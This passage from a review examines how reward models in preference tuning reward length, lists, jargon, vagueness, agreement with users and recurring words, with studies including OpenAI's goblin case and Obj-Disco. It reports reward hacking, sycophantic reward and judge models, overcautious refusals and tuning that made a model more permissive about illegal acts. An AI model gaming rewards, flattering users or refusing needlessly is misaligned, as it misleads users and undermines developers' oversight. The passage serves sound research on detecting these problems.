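Their proof uses one reward model and four reference models. In an adapted version, the reward model gives 1 point per unit of length, confidence and accuracy, and only accuracy matters to the developer. The correction removes the reward for length. The three features are unrelated in the test set, but they are correlated in some of the reference models. With β at 1, tuning each reference model on the corrected reward instead of the original has these effects:

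| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test score is identical in all four rows because the reward model, the correction and the test set are the same. The outcome depends on the reference model, which the test does not cover.

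The theorem shows that a failure can occur despite a good test score, but not how often this happens. There is an exception when the test replies come from the reference model and the developer knows β. The developer can then estimate what the tuned model will do by weighting each reply by exp(reward/β), but this estimate becomes unreliable when tuning favours replies that the reference model rarely writes.

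Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. Wen and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N performance and 0.61 with PPO performance.

A second theorem shows that it would be enough to measure true quality and every unwanted feature in the replies of models tuned with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from how the researchers defined the outcomes, but few developers make all of these measurements.

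An experiment with best-of-N shows that the problem also occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues retested a correction published by Huang, Qiu and colleagues, which estimates how reward usually varies with length and subtracts that amount. Across all prompts together, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only replies to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a mild preference for long replies became a stronger preference for short ones. The corrected reward models chose worse replies than the originals in two of five cases and better replies in two, each time less than two percentage points from an even split.

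### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference tuning, most of them aimed at length. Five made quality worse in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested them. Twelve improved quality in the tuned model, but too few other unwanted features were measured to rule out that the correction had replaced one with another. The evidence for the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on quality. None of the studies of these 30 methods had measured how confident the tuned model's replies sounded, although a length penalty is likely to affect this.

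The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that the methods fail. Nobody had asked for these measurements when most of the methods came out. Some of the five failures are also debatable. Singhal and colleagues' balanced preference pairs count as a failure because the resulting model won only 44% of comparisons on RLCD, although the method succeeded on Stack. Park and colleagues said a fall in one of their win rates, from about 56% to about 45%, was not statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was, though each win rate comes from a single training run.

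To test future corrections, they recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N or a short training run, then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the replies. The judge of quality should not use the same criteria as the reward being optimized. Developers should also repeat the test with at least two reference models from different families, since the theorem shows how much the outcome can depend on the choice of reference model.

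Another check is to report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. A correction that shrinks every score acts like a higher β, so a habit might become less common for that reason alone.

If quality falls, the developer can apply the correction at partial strength. An improvement at half strength suggests that the full correction was too strong. If no partial strength helps, the correction has probably removed something useful, such as the detail in a long answer.

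### Which features count as unwanted

The length-penalty experiment does not follow the recommendation to use several reference models. It used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model judged whether the trivia answers were right. It is good evidence that a length penalty can have this side effect, but a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

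The label "substitution" also depends on treating confidence as irrelevant to quality. Before the penalty, stated confidence predicted which answers were right reasonably well (AUROC 0.72), so users had reason to pay attention to it. A developer who counted confidence as part of quality would call the same results an overcorrection, unless some other unwanted feature had changed. The model would be just as inaccurate, but the developer might look for a different fix.

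Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that unwanted features can't be identified from preference data alone. They also count any change in such a feature as substitution, even a change the developer would welcome, such as a drop in overconfidence.

A developer who tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy could miss other unwanted changes. When Miao and colleagues used the same form of length penalty with PPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, quality still declined late in training. They identified the remaining problem as overcautious refusals, but did not measure whether the models refused more often with the penalty than without it.

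## Lists, jargon and vague claims

Tuned models may also overuse bullet points, use unnecessary technical terms, or mention many aspects of a subject without explaining any of them. Raters may prefer such replies, or the reward model may score them highly even if raters don't prefer them.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by comparing how people and models judged the same pairs of replies. People and reward models mostly agreed about lists but disagreed about jargon and vague claims.

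### Rewriting a reply twice

The pairs come from RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a paired rewrite test that Reber and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose someone asks what exercise does for health, and the original reply says it helps control blood pressure and weight. GPT-4o rewrites this with more jargon. Comparing the reward model's scores for the original and the rewrite would be misleading, because GPT-4o may also have smoothed an awkward sentence or dropped a caveat. RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the jargon version in plain language, and compares the scores of the two rewrites.

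For example, suppose any rewriting by GPT-4o raises a reply's score by 0.5, while jargon lowers it by 0.2. The jargon version then scores 0.3 higher than the original, so the reward model seems to favour jargon. But it scores 0.2 lower than a GPT-4o rewrite without jargon, and that difference is the true effect of jargon.

The side effects of rewriting cancel only if they are the same in both directions, and in this study they may not have been. The instruction for removing jargon is to use language that non-experts can easily understand, so the pairs compare jargon with deliberately simple prose. In the published example of vagueness, the vague reply also has short headings, while the specific reply uses ordinary paragraphs. A reward model that scores the vague reply higher may be responding to the headings.

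Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They took the questions for length, lists and jargon from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. For agreement, they generated questions that express an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy. Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

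Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers recruited judges online for every feature except vagueness, which three of the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise. They had chosen scientific questions because they considered a preference for vague answers to such questions a clear flaw, so their own judgments of vagueness are weaker evidence of what users want.

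They compared these verdicts with the scores of four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the choices of three judge models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One measure, skew, is the share of pairs in which a model favours the version with more of the feature:

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,r(x_i, y_i') > r(x_i, y_i)\,\right]$$

Here *y′* is the version with more of the feature, *y* is the version with less, and *N* is the number of pairs. The other measure, miscalibration, is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently. The term does not refer here to whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

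Skew does not measure how large the difference in scores is. A reward model that scored every list 0.01 higher than the same content in prose would have a skew of 100%. But with β at 0.1, tuning on that difference alone would raise the share of lists from 50% to only 52.5%.

### Where people and reward models disagreed

The reward models scored the version with more list structure higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The version the reward models scored higher differed from the one people chose in only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. But two judges who each picked lists at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs, so the low rate doesn't show that the reward models can distinguish suitable lists from unsuitable ones.

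People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%, and the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. But 47.5% is close to an even split, so the reward models did not generally favour jargon, although people clearly disliked it. If the two versions also score about the same on average, the objective would not have caused the use of jargon but would fail to correct it, like the learning reward in the tutoring experiment.

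The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the researchers' judgments in more than half. Of the two features with the most disagreement, vagueness is therefore more likely to be a habit that the reward model encourages against people's wishes.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with a response being preferred. The average correlation was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and positive for a reward model (+0.36). These averages combine features that people liked, such as lists, with others that they disliked.

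The verdicts on individual pairs are less reliable for length and agreement. The researchers measured consistency by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people choosing at random would average 75%. The actual raters averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for agreement, compared with 80.7% for lists. Because no reward model could match such inconsistent verdicts very closely, the overall rates at which people and models chose each style are more informative for these two features.

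The judge models differed most from people. They favoured the more agreeable version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, whereas people chose it in about 50%. The reward models favoured it less often than people did. A developer who replaces human raters with a judge model could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the raters did not have. These judge models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

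People sometimes prefer a vague reply. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people took the role of users with harmless or malicious motives and rated how chatbots answered potentially unsafe requests. They liked full answers best, followed by deliberately vague replies that gave general information without openly refusing. These vague replies lowered measures such as satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did.

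Zheng and colleagues also tested six reward models, including two of Bharadwaj and colleagues' four. They often ranked the vague reply lowest among the refusals. So reward models can overvalue a vague reply when the alternative is a specific answer, and undervalue it when the alternative is another refusal. A developer who wants users to know when the language model is refusing might agree with the low score.

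### Who labelled the training data

To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a public set of preference data used to train all four reward models. When only one reply used a list, the label favoured that reply 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one reply used jargon. They describe these labels as human annotators' choices and suggest that the reward models exaggerated small leanings in them.

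But people supplied few of the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built the collection mainly from other public datasets, and *Skywork-Reward* lists the source of each part.

| How the preferred reply was chosen | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| A rule that prefers refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 6,709 | 8% |
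| People's ratings of helpfulness | 7,221 | 9% |

Liu and colleagues count the third group as human-labelled in their table, because people had annotated the requests and replies that the rule used. The four reward models were trained on a slightly later version of the data, from which they had removed about 5,000 pairs labelled by ArmoRM, but this hardly changes the shares. If the 2,500 pairs are representative, people rated the helpfulness of the replies in only about 230 of them.

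The 65.5% figure is therefore mostly evidence about ArmoRM, and ArmoRM may not favour lists as such. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removed a particular format from replies that contained it, making 200 pairs for each format. ArmoRM favoured the version with a list in 50.5% of pairs and the version with bold text in 98%. Lists may have won in the Skywork data because they came with bold headings or more useful content. Half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are mathematics problems, where a good solution often has numbered steps.

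The evidence that people like lists is better. People chose lists in the paired rewrites. Zhang and colleagues also found lists and bold text more often in the preferred replies across almost 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users. Raters may therefore prefer lists, and the reward model may also score them higher.

The labels slightly favoured replies with jargon, while people in the rewrite test strongly preferred the plain version. ArmoRM and GPT-4 may have introduced a preference that human raters don't share, or jargon in ordinary replies may tend to come with expertise, which people value. Anyone with the public data could check by comparing the pairs that people rated with those that ArmoRM labelled. If only ArmoRM's labels favoured jargon, the preference would be a specification error inherited from an earlier reward model.

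### Adding counter-examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with further training. They took pairs in which neither reply had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply. The preferred reply stayed the same, so the new pairs trained the reward models to associate the feature with worse replies. They made 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each feature.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The results varied widely between features, as the table shows in percentage points.

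| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance, and the larger of the two relies on the researchers' own verdicts. The apparent deterioration for lists and agreement could be chance, but it is also what the training pairs would be expected to produce. Every new pair puts the feature in the worse reply, which lowers the feature's score whether or not people like it. The reward models already favoured lists about as often as people did, and agreement less often, so lowering the scores for both features moved the models away from people's preferences.

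The corrected reward models did about as well on RewardBench as they had before the correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't tune a language model with them, so their results don't show whether tuning would make replies plainer or more specific. Tuning could also exploit another feature, as it may have done under the length penalty.

### Biases in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models in 2026, including successors to the Skywork models. All five misjudged length and hedging, and the order of the answer options also affected their scores.

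Reward models also favoured agreement with users. The test used only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time.

All five reward models also tended to score replies differently depending on which language model's writing they resembled. For each of 4,800 replies, Fein and colleagues measured how probable the text was per byte under one language model, then subtracted the median for nine others. A high result means that the reply is more typical of that model than of the others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, accounting for 4 to 16% of the variation in the ranking of replies.

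This could lead tuning to reproduce the phrases one model uses most, but the correlation is weak evidence that the reward models give higher scores for the phrasing itself, because replies typical of a strong model may also be more accurate or complete. A test could separate the two explanations by comparing reward scores for the same content written in different models' styles.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model represents each reply as a long list of numbers, *h*, from which it calculates the score. The researchers averaged these numbers over replies with a feature, such as hedging, and over matching replies without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p*. They then removed the part of *h* that lies along it:

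$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With α at 1, the correction removes the whole component of *h* along *p*. Suppose *h* has two numbers, 3 for correctness and 2 for hedging, and the score is the first minus the second. If *p* is (0, 1), the correction leaves (3, 0), and the hedge no longer lowers the score. But if *p*, the direction that separates replies with and without a feature, is (0.6, 0.8), the correction leaves (0.96, −0.72) and removes most of the information about correctness.

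The method worked fairly well for hedging and length. After the correction, the reward models still gave higher scores to direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly, but gave higher scores to hedged answers on those they had ranked incorrectly. In a best-of-N test, the average absolute correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The effect of answer order also fell significantly in three of the five models. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, was 69.3%, compared with 70.1% without them.

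The preference for replies that agree with the user was harder to remove. When the correction made the reward models reject users' wrong suggestions more often, it also had drawbacks, such as making them reject more correct ones. This suggests that agreement and correctness overlap in the reward model's representation. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' phrasing as hard to remove, because it is hard to separate from what the replies say. They did not tune any language models with the corrected reward models either.

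### From biased labels to a tuned model

Zhang and colleagues traced format bias from the labels to a tuned model's replies. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4, favoured the version with a list in 92.5% of paired tests. After they deleted every pair in which a reply contained a list or bold text, a new reward model favoured lists in only 52.5%, so the formatted pairs had created most of the preference. However, the deletion removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

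In a related experiment, researchers started with preference data that had no lists or bold text, then added a few pairs of replies that were identical except that the preferred one used a list. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. A similar addition of pairs for bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Ordinary preference data would probably need more biased pairs to have the same effect, because real replies seldom differ only in format.

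The researchers then tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. They trained the reward model on data with both kinds of added pair. They compared three methods: DPO on a single batch of replies, DPO in three rounds with the model writing new replies before each round, and PPO.

| Stage or method | Replies with a list | Replies with bold text |
|---|---|---|
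| Before preference tuning | 27% | 0.4% |
| DPO, one batch | 45% | 4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 56% | 27% |
| PPO | 47% | 23% |

Both formats became more common under every method, and bold text increased most when the model kept generating new replies for the reward model to score. Zhang and colleagues argue that generating new replies gives the model more chances to exploit the reward model's biases, since changing the format is easier than improving the content.

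But the added pairs may not explain the increase in lists. Other teams tuned two models from the same starting point without these pairs, and those models used lists in 49% and 57% of their replies. Their reward models were trained on other preference data, which may have had its own bias towards lists.

A second experiment has a better control. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to tune Meta's finished Llama-3-8B chat model with four reward models, one of them trained without the preference pairs added to the others' training data. Adding pairs that favoured bold text made the tuned model use more bold. Since the starting model and prompts were the same, this is good evidence that a bias in the labels can pass through the reward model into the replies.

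Lists also became more common after tuning with the reward model trained without the added pairs, although it had scored them higher in only 51% of paired tests. A paired test measures how a list changes the score when the content stays the same. In ordinary replies, a list may come with a fuller or better organised answer, and rewarding that answer makes lists more common too. Tuning can therefore increase a style even when the reward model gives almost no extra score for the style itself.

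Whether an increase in lists is a specification error depends on whether the lists help the user. A developer could find out how much of the increase comes from rewarding content rather than formatting by removing the formatting from each reply before scoring it, then tuning the model on those scores. If lists still became more common, the reward model would be giving higher scores to something else that tends to appear in replies with lists, and training it to ignore formatting would not stop the increase.

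## Recurring words, and searches for habits nobody suspected

A habit can be as small as a single word. Researchers who already suspect a habit, such as using lists or flattery, can count how often it appears before and after tuning, but nobody at OpenAI had a reason to count the word "goblin" until people kept noticing it.

### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company then began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

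GPT-5.4 used the words even more often, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which added a system prompt instructing the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average reply without it.

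During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In an audit, it compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also reuses outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

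OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the goblins.

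### What the evidence shows at each step

Goblin mentions were concentrated in Nerdy replies, but this does not show that a reward caused them, because a prompt that asks for playful language could produce them by itself. The fall in GPT-5.4's mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality is not evidence for the reward either. Mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if every Nerdy user had begun to get ordinary replies, with no change to the model.

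The audit of the reward is stronger evidence. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21. If each dataset were equally likely to show higher or lower rewards for creatures, independently of the others, 16 or more of 21 would show higher rewards only about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI compared several reward signals, which makes it likelier that one would stand out by chance, but it suspected the personality training before it looked.

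It is less certain whether the reward responded to the goblins themselves or to a playful style. The audit compared different outputs for the same task, and an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. OpenAI designed the reward to favour playfulness, so it may have favoured these outputs for their style rather than for the goblins. Scoring two versions of the same reply that differ only in the creature word could separate the two explanations, for example "a little goblin in your code" and "a little bug in your code".

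A small reward advantage could have been enough, because tuning magnifies small gaps. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 would make a rare word about 2.7 times as common. OpenAI has not published its settings or the size of the gap.

Goblin mentions grew in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, as expected if the style transferred. If training adds 1.1 to the log-odds of mentioning a goblin under every prompt, a rate of 2% with the Nerdy prompt becomes 5.8% and a rate of 0.02% without it becomes 0.06%, so both roughly triple. But another reward in the same run, or anything else that made goblins more likely under every prompt, would produce the same pattern. To show that the Nerdy reward caused the growth in replies without the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI would need a run without that reward, and it reports none.

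It is also unclear how much the reused outputs contributed. They could explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned more goblins without the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the fine-tuning examples contained the words.

Removing the reward and filtering the data together is sensible if the aim is to stop a model from mentioning goblins, but it makes the cause harder to identify. Filtering would make the words rarer wherever they had come from, so if a later model stopped using them, the filter alone might have been enough. Separating the two effects would take four training runs: one with both changes, one with neither, and two with one change each. OpenAI gives no goblin rate for a model trained after both changes.

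A specification error best explains the habit in Nerdy replies. OpenAI wanted a playful enthusiast and says it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". That reward did not apply to ordinary replies, so the habit there would be a side effect of generalization that the other rewards discouraged too weakly or not at all. OpenAI doesn't say whether it built the Nerdy reward from preference labels, a language model's judgements or something else. The case therefore shows how a reward for a personality can go wrong in reinforcement learning, but not that anyone comparing two replies preferred the one with the goblin.

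OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. The published part of the Nerdy prompt doesn't mention them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen words that a model already uses sometimes, so earlier training must have produced some mentions of goblins. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Outsiders can't investigate further, because OpenAI has released neither the reward nor the outputs. Still, it did publish a direct check of the suspected reward, whereas it gave no comparable figures when it rolled back GPT-4o.

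### Whether raters prefer the words that models overuse

Readers had noticed years earlier that ChatGPT overused "delve", "intricate" and "realm". One popular explanation is that raters prefer text with such words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this explanation in two steps, the first of which did not require a list of suspected words.

They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one only pretrained and the other Meta's tuned release, and had each write the rest. The tuned version used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the pretrained version. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, but the pretrained version used it only once or twice in all, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained version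 did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the abstracts' human authors did.

Meta's tuning therefore changed the model's vocabulary, but that tuning included supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward argue that preference tuning is the most plausible cause, since they know of no evidence that the other steps lead to overuse of words. This argument is weak because in the studies of sycophancy, most of the increase appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and the same could be true of the increase in "underscore". Some of the 814 words also reflect subject matter. "Radar", for example, is on the list because several abstracts were about radar and only the tuned version stayed on topic.

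The second step tested raters' preferences. The tuned Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward scored each word based on how much more the tuned model used it, then added up the word scores to score each version. They chose 30 pairs of versions of about the same length, one with a high score (7.2 on average) and one with a low score (1.7). They left out versions with any of the 21 best-known "AI words", because "delve" had become notorious. In their earlier experiment, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), 201 people in India had compared abstracts with those words included.

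For the new test, the researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Nearly half failed attention checks, answered too fast or finished too few items, and excluding them left 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and about 135 people rated each pair. They also fitted a model that allows for these repeated ratings, and its standard error works out to about 1.6 points. That puts the preference only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%. They take this model as confirmation, but the test they quote from it compares the preference with 0% when it should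 be compared with 50%. The preference may be real, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

Tuning could still magnify a preference that small, multiplying the odds of the high-scoring version by 2.6 at β = 0.1. However, the two versions in each pair differed in many words at once and may also have differed in sentence structure.

"Nuanced" fits the explanation badly. It had the largest increase of any word, and a single use added 8.3 to a version's score. But raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% otherwise. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off. If so, raters who labelled data before it became a cliché might have reacted differently. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the ratings, and it rests on about a quarter of the pairs.

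Even if raters firmly preferred these words, the reason would still be unclear. They might use the words in their own English, or take them as a sign of quality when skimming an unfamiliar abstract. Most of the overused words were also becoming more common before language models arrived, and raters tend to be young, so the models may be speeding up an existing change in English. A developer who wanted the model to write like its raters would not consider that an error, even if readers elsewhere disliked words like "underscore".

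### Describing preference data

Counting words can reveal a habit that nobody suspected, but only if the habit involves recurring words. It can miss a model's habit of deflecting questions, for example, because the model can do so in many different wordings. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that looks for such patterns in preference data. It takes the pairs of replies and their labels as input and doesn't need a tuned model.

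The method first converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each pair's difference from about four of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the method discards the description if the labels don't match the feature's values.

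Finally, it estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell)$$

Here *z_j* is how much more of feature *j* reply A has than reply B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. Including ℓ keeps the effect of longer replies from being attributed to the feature. The results for seven datasets include several styles that other researchers had to suspect before they could test for them.

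| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
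| PRISM, conversations about values | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment, also about values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Style preferences differ between datasets. Flippant jokes help a reply on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data, so a developer who mixes these sources trains on contradictory labels. Raters within one dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, replies in paragraphs did much worse than replies with bullet points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A model tuned on the pooled labels would give those raters bullet points too.

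Using only these features, the method predicts raters' choices with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. The descriptions therefore leave out about a third of what a reward model can learn. Some of this may be rare habits, since a word that appears in one reply in a thousand is unlikely to get one of the 32 features. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the results are weak evidence about style in mathematics or programming.

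### Reconstructing a reward from a model's changing replies

Preference data can't reveal what a reward model learned from it, or what tuning then did with the scores. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start from the other end. Their method, Obj-Disco, takes a set of prompts, versions of a language model saved at several points during tuning, and the reward for each version's replies. It looks for a few plain-language objectives whose weighted sum reproduces the reward:

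$$r(x,y) \approx w_1 s_1(x,y) + w_2 s_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k s_k(x,y)$$

Each *s* is a judge model's score for how well reply *y* meets one objective, and each *w* is that objective's weight. The search starts with no objectives and adds them one at a time:

1. Sample 100 prompts and keep the 25 for which the current sum predicts the reward worst, on average over the saved versions.
2. Show a language model the replies to three of these prompts at a time, in order of training, and ask it for two short descriptions of what is changing. Include the objectives already found, so that it looks for something new.
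3. Have the judge score replies on each description, recalculate the weights, and keep the description that most improves the prediction for the last saved version.
4. Check that other judge models give similar scores from the description alone, and that the average score follows a simple curve over training, such as steady growth.
5. Add the description if it passes both checks, then repeat with whatever the sum still fails to predict.

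Suppose the objective "more detail" predicts a reward of 0.6 for replies that actually earn 0.9. The next round concentrates on prompts with gaps like this. If the replies to those prompts describe crimes more and more freely, the language model may propose that as the next objective.

The researchers tested Obj-Disco on rewards they had built from three objectives they chose themselves. For summaries, these were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language, weighted equally. In a published example, Obj-Disco had to find five objectives. The first three closely matched the true ones, and the last two were related but narrower.

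The researchers mainly tested the discovered objectives indirectly, by tuning a new model on them and dividing the true reward it got by that of a model tuned on the true reward itself. Obj-Disco scored above 90% with both the constructed rewards and several public reward models. These scores may overstate its success, because the measure doesn't subtract the reward the model got before tuning. If an untuned model gets 0.7 and a fully tuned one gets 0.8, the untuned model would already score 88%.

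A test with people gave more modest results. Sixteen participants made 480 choices about which of four replies most resembled one from the originally tuned model. They picked the reply from the model tuned on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a simpler method that asks a language model for all the objectives at once, and 20.6% for the untuned model.

Applied to three public reward models with the same dialogue prompts, Obj-Disco produced quite different descriptions. The numbers are the weights.

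| Reward model | Some of the objectives found |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Factual accuracy (0.66), less explicit content (0.48), varied and specialized vocabulary (0.34) |
| Skywork, 3 billion parameters | Coherent, logical explanations (1.20), empathetic validation of feelings (0.44), avoiding harmful queries (0.37) |
| Skywork, 1 billion parameters | Cautious ambiguity on controversial topics (0.37), safety and ethical disclaimers (0.29) |

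A developer might not want a model to validate feelings or to be cautiously ambiguous, and the reward model's accuracy on a standard test would not reveal either style.

The researchers also looked for harmful objectives in a model they had tuned with a small reward model for helpfulness. Obj-Disco found at least one, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", in 58.8% of 34 runs. The simpler method never did. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1% of runs, and the difference from Obj-Disco could be due to chance. So the results don't show that an open-ended search works better than a good list of candidates, although a language model had drawn up the list of 15 from the tuned model's replies.

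Obj-Disco could easily miss a rare word like "goblin". With five saved versions and 25 prompts, the language model reads 125 replies per round. If one reply in a thousand contains the word, there is about a 12% chance that at least one of the 125 does, and a single occurrence wouldn't show a trend. Counting words in successive models is a much better way to catch it.

### From a description to a cause

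The sustainability result shows how a description can mislead. Raters in Community Alignment were probably penalizing irrelevance, not environmental advice itself. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. A dislike of environmental advice would also be odd in this group, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

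Descriptions can also change from run to run. In the search for harmful objectives, one run of Obj-Disco found growing permissiveness about illegal acts, and another found that the model was learning to "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities". Both objectives had small weights (0.08 and 0.03), and each may have captured part of a change that neither describes well. The judge may also interpret a description differently than a person would. When people scored replies on the same objectives, their scores correlated only 0.50 with the judge's.

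Changing an objective that a method has identified gives better evidence, though the result can be ambiguous in the same way as with OpenAI's filter. The Obj-Disco researchers replaced a harmful objective with its opposite, tuned again, and found nothing harmful in ten further runs. But rewarding a model for avoiding harmful advice should reduce such advice whatever had caused it.

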